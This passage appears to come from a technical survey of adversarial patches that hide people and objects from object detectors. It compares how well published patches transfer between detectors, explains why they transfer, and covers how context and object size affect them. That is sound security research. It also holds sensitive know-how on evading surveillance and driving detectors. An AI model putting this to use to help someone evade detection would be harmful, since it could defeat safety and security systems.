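Random patterns score between 17% and 23%, so the other patches' scores include many images in which covering a person with any pattern, or the loose rule for images, was enough. Averaged over the seven detectors, the random pattern scores 20%, the patch of Thys and colleagues 26%, T-SEA 35% and the new patch 46%. Every adversarial patch beats the random pattern on every detector, so the weak claim that one pattern can lower several unseen detectors' scores for people still holds under the new measure. On YOLOv4, though, the patch of Thys and colleagues is barely better than a random one.

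Against Faster R-CNN, the T-SEA patch was clearly better than the patch of Thys and colleagues when judged by AP, but worse when judged by PASR. T-SEA lowered AP to 53.4, compared with 82.5 for the random pattern, but raised PASR by only 3 points. Thys and colleagues' patch lowered AP only to 74.7, yet hid somebody in more images.

AP and PASR also rank the source detectors differently. T-SEA patches trained on YOLOv2 and on YOLOv3 left unseen detectors in these collections with nearly the same average AP, 50 and 52, but the patches' PASR averaged 35% and 49%. The YOLOv2 patch, the most successful in the AP results of Huang and colleagues, had the lowest PASR of all eight sources.

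PASR averaged about 52% over all 56 pairs of different source and victim detectors, although Cao and colleagues describe it as "up to 52%". Individual pairs ranged from 31% (YOLOv2 to YOLOv4) to 86% (SSD to YOLOv3-tiny). Six of the eight detectors are YOLO versions, so 30 of the 56 pairs are within one family. The same patches also worked on three newer detectors, with a PASR, depending on the source, of 34% to 46% on the transformer detector RT-DETRv2, 35% to 43% on YOLOv8 and 39% to 52% on YOLO11. There is no random control for these three. If its PASR were near 20%, as it was for the older detectors, the pattern itself would account for roughly 15 to 30 percentage points.

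People in the driving photographs are mostly small, which makes the results hard to compare directly with other papers. Cao and colleagues also report results on Inria, the dataset that Huang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues used. For the T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv2, ASR averaged 53% over the unseen detectors, but PASR averaged only 25%. More than half of the people lacked a valid box, yet in three quarters of the images every person was still touched by at least one box. AP averaged 31.6 in this test, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported 9.2 for the same method and dataset, so results depend on details of the set-up as well as on the measure.

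The new patch did little better on Inria. Its average PASR on unseen detectors was between 17% and 31%, depending on the source detector. With YOLOv4 as the source, it had a slightly lower AP than T-SEA (22.4 against 24.6) and a lower PASR (17% against 23%). Cao and colleagues found that it also sometimes broke a box into fragments, and they suspect that parts of the pattern had come to resemble a head.

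These results contradict the middle claim, that one pattern can hide most people from most unseen detectors, at least for the patches tested. The upper limit above means that at least 69% of people in the Inria photographs, averaged image by image, still had a detection box on some part of them. A few of those boxes may have been drawn for neighbouring people, but the conclusion would be reversed only if a large share were.

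Failed transfers remain failures under the stricter count, because a person with a valid box also has an overlapping one. The low ASR on Faster R-CNN in *AdvSerial* would have been no higher if the paper had counted only people without any box. Reported successes are less certain. TriPatch's losses directly reward boxes that no longer fit the person, and the paper measures digital transfer only by AP. Yan and colleagues' patch targets only the scores, but so does T-SEA, whose success shrank most under PASR. The AP of 8.89 on DETR could mean that Yan and colleagues' patch hid nearly everybody, or that DETR still drew poorly fitting boxes on most people. Neither TriPatch nor Yan and colleagues report how many people had no box at all.

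## Explanations of why a patch transfers

In ordinary patch training, only the source detector affects the pattern. If the patch also lowers another detector's scores, the two detectors must react alike to something neither saw in training. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Detectors may learn the same fragile features from similar photographs, they may separate "person" from "no person" along similar boundaries, or they may have the same weakness because they share components and training methods. Or the patch may act as a false object that competes with the real one. Several could be true at once, but they imply different results for detectors that nobody has attacked yet. Much of the theory comes from work on classifiers and faint changes to whole images, so it may not apply to patches on detectors.

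### Fragile features

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in 2019. Photographs contain many patterns that help predict a label but that people don't notice, such as slight regularities in texture. Training a network only to predict labels does nothing to stop it from using these patterns. Some of them are fragile, meaning that a small change to the picture can add or remove them.

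To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a network took them for another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. Almost all of the labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still recognised ordinary pictures far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the class. Other networks trained on similar pictures would probably learn some of the same patterns, and an attack that exploits them would then transfer.

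Later work disputes parts of this account. Attacks transfer better when the source network's training stops early, and a common explanation is that networks learn fragile features late. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon found that stopping early helps even when networks learn from data with fragile features. They attribute the benefit to side effects on how the network learns. Their finding weakens one argument for the theory, but not the relabelling experiment.

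*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks exploit the way a network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it lets them overlap, so a change to one feature partly activates others. Correlations in the training data constrain which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, and an attack on one works on another. In networks without overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Ilyas and colleagues treat the pattern as a genuine sign of the class, which this theory doesn't require. Under both theories, similar training data should help an attack transfer.

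A patch can also be much bolder than the alterations in these experiments. It can contain robust features, such as the shape of a face, as well as fragile ones, so fragile features may explain only part of its effect.

### Boundaries and internal representations

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the images at which its answer changes from one label to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single disturbance that works on most natural photographs. They found that the shortest routes across the boundary run in similar directions for many photographs, so one disturbance can push many of them across. This explains why an attack can be universal on one network. The attack can transfer only if the boundaries of other networks run in similar directions too.

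*Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* provides some support for this, reporting that universal disturbances carry over between tasks, models and datasets. But aligned boundaries describe the agreement between networks without explaining its cause, which could be similar training data or similar components.

A convolutional detector and a transformer represent an image in very different ways, which might seem to rule out a shared weakness. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show that it doesn't have to. In their simplest model, a network turns an image x into a list of H features, φ(x), and combines them using a list of weights, w. A second network stores the same information differently, with an invertible matrix Q mixing the features and its weights compensating for this:

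$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every image, so any change to the image has exactly the same effect on both. The result is different if the attacker adds a disturbance δ directly to the features. The first network's output then changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the strongest disturbance of its size for the first network, the second change is on average only about

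$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times as large as the first. With 512 features that is 3.5%, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. They computed disturbances meant to make 20 pictures of one class pass for another. Disturbances added to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been used to compute them. Disturbances added to the internal features did much worse on those networks. Those added to the first layer's features did somewhat better than those added to later layers, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

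A patch changes the image, so different internal representations don't by themselves prevent transfer. But the proof assumes that both networks respond identically to every image, including those with patches. Real detectors don't, since their scores under the same patch are very different. The ten classifiers also shared a design and training data, so either could explain why they responded alike.

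### Detectors with and without shared photographs

Tests of transfer usually give the attacker a large advantage by training the source and victim models on exactly the same data, which a real attacker may not have. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) criticises this practice. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) does too, and concludes that published estimates of transfer are probably too high.

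In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained detectors built on Darknet, the network used in early YOLO versions, on sets of photographs that overlapped to different degrees. They then computed TOG attacks, which faintly alter the whole image, on one model and tried them on another. The attacks transferred better between models that shared more training data.

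In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (2025), Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues ran a larger experiment with photographs of ships. They trained six YOLO models on each of three collections and on every combination of them, which gave 42 detectors, and used each detector to attack all 42. The attack was a version of TOG that makes detectors report ships that aren't there, and it could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The table shows the average percentage by which the attack lowered AP when the source detector had trained on a single collection. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because three sevenths of the victims shared no training photographs with such a source.

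| Source's training photographs | All victims | No shared photographs | Some shared photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% | 21.9% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 7.4% | 10.3% |
| Average | 9.4% | 5.3% | 12.5% |

On average, the attack did more than twice as much damage when the detectors were trained on the same photographs, but almost all of the difference comes from ABOships-PLUS. Detectors trained on that collection, which contains many small ships, were also the easiest to fool. The first row therefore exaggerates the effect of sharing photographs, because every victim that shared them with an ABOships source was one of these easily fooled detectors. The average is fairer because each collection appears equally often among the victims.

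The last column also includes attacks in which a patch was tested on the detector used to make it, which make up 6 of every 144. Even if each of these had eliminated all correct detections, the other attacks would still have lowered AP by an average of 8.7%, compared with 5.3% without shared photographs.

Sources trained on all three collections lowered AP by 11.2% on average, significantly more than the 9.4% for sources trained on one. But among pairs without shared photographs, sources trained on two collections had no significant advantage over those trained on one. More varied training data therefore seems to have helped mainly by making shared photographs more likely.

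Manasut and colleagues also report that the choice of YOLO version matters only when the detectors share data. This finding is less certain, because they seem to have swapped the numbers of attacks in the two groups. They report that 432 of the 1,764 attacks were between detectors with shared photographs, but that must be the number for detectors without shared photographs.

These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of training data. The detectors of Manasut and colleagues all started from weights trained on COCO, so even those that shared no ship photographs had some training in common. The collections of ship photographs also differ in the size of the ships, so detectors that shared no photographs were also trained on different kinds of photographs. On the fragile-feature account, the difference in kind should matter more than the lack of shared photographs, because two separate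 collections of street scenes can contain the same regularities without sharing any pictures.

Studies of classifiers support this distinction. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* reports that in earlier experiments, attacks aimed at a chosen label stayed effective without shared training data, provided that the source and victim had many classes in common. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) also reports that its attack still worked when the source's training data did not overlap with the victim's or had a different distribution.

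Retraining a detector on new photographs can weaken some attacks and leave others almost unchanged. Winter and colleagues further trained a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on unaltered Pascal VOC photographs and tested it against the same set of attacks. Its mean AP without an attack stayed at 75.8. Under EBAD, which causes wrong labels, mean AP rose from 22.0 to 48.7. Under OSFD, which disrupts the detector's features, it rose only from 6.6 to 8.3. Winter and colleagues think the detector became more robust because the further training brought it closer to the test photographs, which also came from VOC.

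### Shared backbones and training methods

Most detectors contain a backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features. Engineers often train a backbone on classification and then reuse it in many detectors. A weakness in a shared backbone could therefore affect detectors that have little else in common.

The benchmark by Winter and colleagues allows a rough test, because all seven of its detectors were trained on COCO. The next table shows the percentage by which three attacks lowered the mean AP of five victim detectors. CAA, which exploits the objects' context, and EBAD were computed using YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, while OSFD was computed using Faster R-CNN alone. The Faster R-CNN had a ResNet-50 backbone.

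| Victim | Backbone | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 36.0% | 96.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 47.4% | 93.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8% | 16.7% | 77.6% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6% | 10.9% | 70.2% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The two victims with ResNet-50 lost the most under every attack. Mask R-CNN has the same two-stage design as Faster R-CNN but a different backbone, and it lost far less than DETR under CAA and EBAD. In this comparison, a shared backbone predicted transfer better than a shared way of producing boxes.

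This could help explain conflicting results on transformers. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) notes that attacks computed on Faster R-CNN work on other convolutional detectors but do poorly on transformer detectors. DETR is an exception, though its backbone is convolutional.

Another explanation is that more accurate detectors may be more resistant, whatever their backbone. FCOS and DETR had mean APs of 78.9 and 80.3 on unaltered photographs, whereas the other three had between 86.9 and 89.6. The strength of the attack also matters, since OSFD still lowered Mask R-CNN's and YOLOX's mean AP by at least 70%.

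With actual patches, similar training data is not enough for good transfer. All 28 detectors in the study by Bayer and colleagues had COCO weights, yet patches trained on RT-DETR transferred poorly. A shared design isn't enough either, because a patch that Wu and colleagues trained on YOLOv3 lost about half its strength against a YOLOv3 with new weights. In both studies, transfer was also stronger in one direction than in the other. If a patch exploited only weaknesses that two detectors share equally, transfer should be about equal in both directions. A patch may instead combine shared weaknesses with ones specific to the detector it was trained on, in proportions that depend on that detector.

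Shared training methods can also give different detectors the same weakness, and their sensitivity to mid-grey squares may be an example. If this sensitivity comes from the grey filling in training images, it is unrelated to what people look like, and a developer could remove it by changing the filling.

### A false object

*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* suggests a more visible mechanism. The researchers trained a patch to lower a face detector's scores for candidate boxes that fitted a real face well. The patch covered a quarter of the face's box, at the top. They started from random noise, photographs of objects such as a lemon or a parachute, and photographs of faces. In every case the patch came to look like a face, and the detector found a face on it. The same happened with other backbones, other patch sizes and positions, and different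 types of detector (SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN).

The table gives results for their main detector, SLN, on the easiest part of the WIDER FACE photographs. It counts only detections with a confidence above 0.99.

| Patch on the face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Photographs of four objects | 98.9% to 99.1% | 51.8% to 55.2% |
| Photographs of three other faces | 51.8% to 98.4% | 30.2% to 39.5% |
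| Trained on SLN, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Trained on SSD | 42.5% | 29.9% |
| Trained on RetinaNet | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN | 32.9% | 3.8% |

The three photographs of faces clearly lowered recall, by 12 to 25 percentage points more than any of the four objects or the noise did, although the paper states that a photograph of a face causes no significant drop. A second face on the forehead therefore interferes with detection even without optimisation, though much less than a trained patch does.

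The patches from SSD and RetinaNet left recall at almost the same level as the most effective of the three photographs, so much of their transfer may have come from their resemblance to a face. The patch from Faster R-CNN lowered recall much further, but that detector used SLN as its first stage, so this was hardly a test on an unfamiliar detector.

A false face on the patch probably suppresses the real one before NMS, when the network scores its candidate boxes. A false face that fills the patch has an IoU of only 0.25 with the real face's box, so NMS with a typical limit of 0.5 would keep both. SLN was trained to treat a box as background if its IoU with a face was below 0.4. It might therefore score a box around the real head as background, as if it were a badly placed box around the small face on the patch. The experiments don't test this mechanism.

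A patch can hide faces without being detected as a face itself. The researchers trained three more kinds of patch with losses that also penalised confident detections on the patch. SLN no longer found faces on these patches, and precision stayed above 98%. Recall fell to between 20.6% and 25.5%, about 30 percentage points lower than with random noise. The face-like patch was even more effective, but its loss also differed in other ways, so its resemblance to a face may not explain the whole difference.

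The false-object account probably explains less about patches that hide people. The original face patch could become a face because its training loss didn't count boxes that fitted only the patch. Thys and colleagues lowered the highest score anywhere in the image, and Wu and colleagues penalised all candidate boxes with high scores, so their training also suppressed false people on the patch. Wu and colleagues' patch also hid televisions and chairs, which competition from a false person doesn't readily explain.

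Some person patches may still work partly by creating false objects. One of the patches by Thys and colleagues made YOLOv2 detect a teddy bear, and Cao and colleagues suspected that parts of their own pattern looked like a head. But a false person does little to help someone avoid an alarm, because the detector still reports a person in the same place.

### New architectures, new data and a decisive experiment

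The explanations lead to different expectations for a detector that played no part in a patch's training.

| Explanation | New architecture, familiar training data | Familiar architecture, new training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | The patch still works if the new network learns the same features | The patch weakens if the new photographs lack these features |
| Aligned boundaries | Depends on whether data or architecture aligns them | Depends on the same question |
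| Shared components or methods | The patch weakens, unless the detector keeps the old backbone or training method | The patch still works, especially if the detector starts from the same weights |
| False object | The patch still works if the new network recognises the false object | The patch still works if the new photographs teach the detector to recognise it |

Architecture clearly matters, because attacks made on RT-DETR transfer poorly and DINO resists attacks made on convolutional networks, even though all of these detectors were trained on COCO. The experiments with ships suggest that training data matters too. Neither result shows which has the larger effect on a patch that hides people. The two effects are hard to separate because detectors with a new architecture usually also have a new backbone, a new training method and higher accuracy, while detectors trained on new data often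 start from existing weights.

An experiment could separate these factors by training detectors with every combination of two backbones, two collections of photographs of people and two kinds of starting weights, random or already trained on other pictures. Five detectors for each of the eight combinations would make 40, about as many as Manasut and colleagues trained. The five in each group would differ only in their random seeds, to show how much transfer varies by chance. Researchers would then train a patch on each detector, test it alongside control patches on the other 39, and count the people who get no box.

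If fragile features in the data are the main cause, patches should transfer well between detectors that have different backbones but were trained on the same photographs, and poorly between detectors that share a backbone but were trained on different photographs. If the backbone is the main cause, the reverse should be true. If patches transfer well only among detectors that started from the same pre-trained weights, that would suggest the detectors inherited a weakness from earlier training. Researchers could test the boundary account by measuring, before using any patch, whether the same small changes to a photograph lower the scores of two detectors. If boundaries matter, patches should transfer better between detectors whose scores fall in response to the same changes.

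Testing the false-object account requires different patches. The researchers could train one set with a penalty on detections that cover only the patch, and another set without it. They could also test ordinary photographs of people and turn the trained patches upside down, which preserves their colours but makes any figure on them harder to recognise. If false detections of people on the patch cause the transfer, the penalty should remove most of it, and the photographs should work about as well as the trained patches on unseen detectors.

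## The role of surroundings and of object size

A worn patch changes only part of the wearer's image. Detectors also use the surrounding context, which the patch leaves mostly unchanged. How much this context helps the detector depends on how large an area of the image affects each prediction and how much of that area the person fills.

### How surroundings reach a prediction

A filter in a convolutional layer usually combines 3 by 3 neighbouring positions. When a second layer of such filters combines the results of the first, each of its outputs depends on 5 by 5 pixels. If the network then halves its resolution, every further step across the grid corresponds to two pixels of the original image instead of one. The image area that can affect one output, which researchers call the receptive field, therefore grows quickly with depth. Its width is

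$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

where k_l is the width of the filters in layer l and s_i is the factor by which layer i reduces the resolution.

In YOLOv2's last stage, one step across the grid corresponds to 32 pixels, so each layer of 3-by-3 filters widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. Six such layers add 384 pixels, bringing the receptive field to 566 pixels, wider than the 416-pixel image. Any pixel in the image can therefore affect the output of a cell near the middle of the grid, though pixels close to the object usually have more influence.

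The receptive field is the same size for large and small objects. The table compares two people in a 416-pixel image, each three times as tall as they are wide. Each wears a square patch three quarters as wide as their body, the size Bayer and colleagues used in 2024.

| | Person 120 pixels wide | Person 16 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Person's box | 120 × 360 | 16 × 48 |
| Patch | 90 × 90 | 12 × 12 |
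| Patch as a share of the box | 19% | 19% |
| Patch as a share of the image | 4.7% | 0.08% |
| Surroundings as a share of the image | 75% | 99.6% |

The patch covers the same share of both people, but on the smaller one it has only 144 pixels instead of 8,100. If the original pattern measures 300 by 300 pixels, each of those 144 pixels averages a 25-by-25 block, so any finer detail disappears. In the smaller person's image, the surroundings fill almost the whole frame.

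This geometry suggests that a worn patch should be less effective on a person who appears small in the image, because the patch covers few pixels and leaves much of the context unchanged. But a small figure also provides the detector with little information, so an attack that alters the surroundings could reduce detection of small figures more than that of large ones.

### Patches that touch no object

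A patch placed away from an object can affect the object's detection only through context. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of photographs from Pascal VOC, covering less than 6% of the image. They trained a separate patch for each of the 20 classes, using half of the photographs for training and half for testing. They left out photographs in which an object of the attacked class overlapped the patch, and ignored false detections on the patch itself when they calculated average precision (AP).

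The patches lowered YOLOv2's mean AP from 76.85 to 56.24. In a parallel test on single photographs, a white square, random noise and a patch showing an unrelated object each changed mean AP by less than 0.3 points. Because the patch covers no part of the object, the pattern causes the whole loss.

Saha and colleagues describe the detector as blind to the chosen class, but that description fits some classes much better than others. Average precision fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 87.59 to 42.07 for trains, but only from 75.41 to 65.20 for people and hardly at all for dining tables. These figures include detections with confidence as low as 0.005, so the pattern might hide more people from a system with a higher threshold.

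Saha and colleagues then tried to make YOLOv2 depend less on context, in three ways:

- **Penalty.** During training, they measured how strongly each part of the image's features affected a detection and penalised any influence from outside the object's box.
- **Pasted objects.** They cut objects out of some training photographs and pasted them into others, so that surroundings became a less reliable clue.
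- **Narrow field.** They reduced the filters in the last stage to a width of 1, which by the formula above shrinks the receptive field from 566 pixels to 182.

They trained new patches against each version.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Mean AP, no patch | Mean AP, patch | AP for people, no patch | AP for people, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 | 75.41 | 65.20 |
| Penalty | 76.09 | 64.84 | 74.12 | 67.05 |
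| Pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 66.02 | 64.26 |
| Narrow field | 59.55 | 59.57 | 66.01 | 65.85 |

The patch had no measurable effect on the version with the narrow field, which is strong evidence that it works through the large receptive field. That version was also much less accurate on ordinary photographs. Loss of context may be one reason, but the smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity, and a field of 182 pixels can't cover a large object. AP fell by 34 points for sofas and 33 for trains, but by only 6 for bottles.

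The penalty lowered accuracy by less than one point and almost halved the damage, from 20.6 points to 11.3. For people, the damage fell from 10.2 points to 7.1. A detector can therefore depend less on distant parts of the image with little loss of accuracy, at least on these photographs.

Saha and colleagues also trained patches for photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset, where AP fell from 51.7 to 34.2 for people and from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars. These losses are larger than on Pascal VOC, but the smaller size of people and cars in street scenes may not be the reason. The detector had trained on Pascal VOC and was less accurate on KITTI to begin with, and the researchers cropped the wide frames to squares, which made everything in them relatively larger. They don't report results by object size.

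According to Saha and colleagues, Lee and Kolter made a background patch that suppresses all detections in a scene, and another group designed signboards that keep a detector from finding the stop signs above them. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that perturbs the background to produce more false detections. They also tested DPatch, which doesn't have to lie on an object, and found that it worked better where objects were present. DPatch lowered mean AP by 6.4% on Faster R-CNN and 4.0% on YOLOv3, whereas DPAttack, which places its pattern on the objects, lowered it by 20.0% and 22.7%. The comparison is unfair to DPatch, though, because each attack had only ten optimisation steps and DPatch normally needs at least a thousand.

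All of Saha and colleagues' results are white-box. When Labarbarie and colleagues tried corner patches on a YOLOv2 with different weights, the patches lost almost all of their effect. Wu and colleagues' patches, which lay on the person, kept much more of their effect when the weights changed. Two networks of the same design may use a person's appearance in similar ways but use a pattern in a distant corner quite differently when detecting that person.

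### A patch that waits for another object

A nearby object can also activate a patch. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained stop-sign patches that were meant to be harmless until another object appeared near the sign. In the digital tests, this object was a frisbee. An attack counted as successful only if the detector found the sign without the frisbee and missed it with the frisbee. The table gives the success rates. The tests on the source detector used COCO photographs as backgrounds.

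| Source detector | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on YOLOv5 | Tested on EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 85.4% | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 46.9% | 87.9% | 30.9% |
| EfficientDet | 26.1% | 27.5% | 69.9% |

Success fell to about half between the two YOLO versions and to less than a third between either version and EfficientDet, another convolutional detector. Jiang and colleagues infer that detectors of similar design treat context similarly. They found the same pattern in networks that label every pixel of an image. Transfer succeeded in 55% to 60% of cases between two transformer networks, but in only 23% to 39% between a transformer and a convolutional network.

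It is less clear whether context caused the drop. Jiang and colleagues also made patches that respond to coloured light shining directly on them, with no second object. These patches' success rate fell from between 72% and 86% on the source detector to between 32% and 46% on others. That test was stricter, because the patch had to hide the sign under one colour and change its label under another. It also used different photographs. But the result shows that a patch that needs a trigger can lose much of its effect on another detector even when the trigger isn't part of the surroundings.

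With a printed patch and a real traffic cone as the trigger, the attack worked best when the cone was close. YOLOv5 missed the sign in 95.5% of frames when the cone stood within 5 cm of it, but in only 51.5% at 15 to 20 cm. Beyond 30 cm the cone had a negligible effect, so a large receptive field doesn't mean that all context counts equally. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training may have varied the trigger's position too little, which would make the short range a property of this patch as much as of the detector. Maps of the image areas that most influenced YOLOv5 highlighted the stop sign when the cone was absent and the cone when the attack succeeded.

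They also offer a proof that, in any nonlinear model trained as a whole, one part of the image can alter the effect of another. This conclusion is too general, because a model that squares each pixel value and adds the results is nonlinear, yet no pixel alters the effect of any other. Researchers need to show for each kind of network whether surroundings can trigger a patch, as the experiments do for these detectors.

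### Two findings about small objects

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that small objects are more vulnerable to attack. Cao and colleagues report that patches trained on low-resolution photographs perform poorly on high-resolution driving images, where people take up less of the picture. If small people are easier to hide, the patches should do better on the driving images.

In their tests of EBAD, the faint whole-image attack, Nguyen and colleagues computed the alterations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and on YOLOv3. The table shows the percentage by which mean AP fell, separately for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels in area), large ones (over 96 by 96) and those in between.

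| Victim detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 27.2% | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| RTMDet-L | 17.1% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Grounding DINO with Swin-B | 11.9% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| YOLOv3 (source) | 20.8% | 17.7% | 22.4% |

AP fell by the largest percentage on small objects for every detector except YOLOv3 itself. This may be partly because the loss is measured as a percentage. Detectors usually score lower on small objects, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage. For example, if a detector has an AP of 20 on small objects and 50 on large ones, a 4-point drop on each is a 20% loss for small objects and an 8% loss for large ones.

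The scores also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises misplaced boxes. Shifting a box sideways by 3 pixels lowers its IoU to 0.68 if it is 16 pixels wide, but only to 0.96 if it is 160 pixels wide. An attack that moves all boxes by the same few pixels would therefore seem to affect mainly small objects. Nguyen and colleagues report the effect of random noise only for all sizes together, so any disturbance, adversarial or not, may also reduce detection of small objects more than of large ones.

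Cao and colleagues' claim is about patches worn by people. They trained on Inria photographs, which average about 640 pixels on a side, and tested on seven driving datasets whose images are 1,233 to 1,920 pixels wide. The next table compares the two settings for the older T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv2. It gives the average AP, attack success rate (ASR) and PASR over seven unseen detectors. PASR is the share of images in which at least one person has no overlapping box.

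| Photographs | AP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inria | 31.6 | 53% | 25% |
| Seven driving collections | 52.2 | 40% | 36% |

The patch was clearly weaker on the driving images by AP and ASR, as Cao and colleagues maintain. It was stronger by PASR, perhaps because one small, distant person whom the detector barely found before the attack can be enough for the attack to count as a success. A small person also leaves less room for separate boxes around the head and legs, which may be why ASR and PASR are so much closer on the driving images.

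Across the seven collections, the T-SEA patch had its lowest attack success rate (31%) on the two from KITTI, whose images have the fewest pixels, and its highest (50%) on bdd100k, whose images are 1,280 by 720 pixels. But image resolution is a poor measure of how large the people appear, and Cao and colleagues did not sort the people by size. The collections also differ in lighting, cameras and street scenes.

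Their remedy is to make people smaller half of the time during training, so that the patch must work at both sizes. The program pads a training photograph to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, and the detector then shrinks the padded picture to its usual input size. A photograph that was originally 640 pixels wide now fills only a third of the width. A person who would have been 120 pixels wide is now 40, and a patch of 90 by 90 pixels becomes 30 by 30.

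Averaged over all eight source detectors, ASR on the driving datasets rose from 45% with T-SEA to 53% with the new method, and PASR rose from 46% to 55%. The new method also changed the loss, and the published ablation varies only the loss, so it is unknown how much the padding contributed.

### Why the two findings can both be true

A whole-image attack doesn't weaken as an object shrinks. EBAD could change every pixel, on the object and around it, by up to 10 steps on a scale of 255. In the earlier example, a whole-image attack changes 129,856 pixels outside the larger person's box and 172,288 outside the smaller person's. A worn patch changes no pixels outside the box, and its area falls from 8,100 pixels on the larger person to 144 on the smaller. Small objects can therefore be more vulnerable to whole-image attacks and less vulnerable to worn patches.

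Two further experiments support the part of this explanation that concerns the patch. Jiang and colleagues varied the size of their light-triggered patches. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels rarely worked on YOLOv3, and larger patches generally succeeded more often. But a patch of 70 by 170 pixels succeeded more often (60.4%) than a larger one of 120 by 120 (53.2%), probably because of its position on the sign.

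Saha and colleagues blurred images containing their corner patches, which removes fine detail much as shrinking does, and YOLOv2's mean AP recovered from 56.24 to 71.53. When they included the blur in training, the new patches lowered mean AP to 53.25. The first patches relied on fine detail, but patches can work without it if they are trained under the conditions in which they will be used. Padding may help Cao and colleagues' patches for the same reason.

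The other part of the explanation, that altered surroundings harm the detection of small objects more, has less support. Saha and colleagues' corner patches changed only the surroundings. They had little effect on the detection of bottles, which are usually small in photographs, but a large effect on the detection of trains and aeroplanes. These classes differ in many ways besides size. Aeroplanes, for example, nearly always appear against the sky or a runway, which may make a detector rely heavily on context.

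The two groups of experiments also differ in purpose: EBAD is meant to cause wrong labels, while the patches are meant to make detectors miss people. A fair test would show the same people at several sizes to the same detectors under four conditions: a worn patch that shrinks with the person, a background patch of fixed size, a whole-image alteration meant to hide people, and random noise of the same strength. If the explanation is right, the worn patch should become less effective as people shrink, but the background patch and the whole-image alteration should not.

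Small size also makes a patch harder to find. Cao and colleagues tested NAPGuard, a program that detects adversarial patches in images. Its average precision was 99.5 on Inria but 42.9 to 58.2 on four driving datasets. NAPGuard was trained on Inria, so unfamiliar scenes may have contributed to the drop.

### Objects seen from above

Aerial and satellite images are an extreme case of small objects in large surroundings. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide measures 15 by 6 pixels in a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel. A patch three quarters as wide as its roof would be between 4 and 5 pixels across and contain about 20 pixels, too few for a detailed pattern. In a drone image at 5 cm per pixel, the same patch would be 27 pixels across.

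A patch on the ground beside a car can be larger than one on its roof. A sheet 3 metres square would measure 10 by 10 pixels in the satellite image, five times the area of the roof patch. It would have to work entirely through context, like the corner patches of Saha and colleagues, but it would be much closer to the object it hides.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Andrew Du and colleagues placed patches on or near real cars and photographed the cars from above. They reported that the patches made detection significantly worse. They considered weather, lighting and distance to the camera the main difficulties for an attack on satellite images.

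A patch that works on cars from above may not work on people in street scenes. From above, a detector sees roofs of similar shape on a flat background, always from nearly the same angle, which makes it easier for a common pattern to work. Cao and colleagues describe another aerial patch, whose loss adds a box's objectness to the largest overlap with the object. They point out that the two terms can refer to different boxes, because the box that fits the object best may already have a low objectness score. A patch for small targets therefore still has to suppress many candidate boxes.

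### Checking whether objects fit the scene

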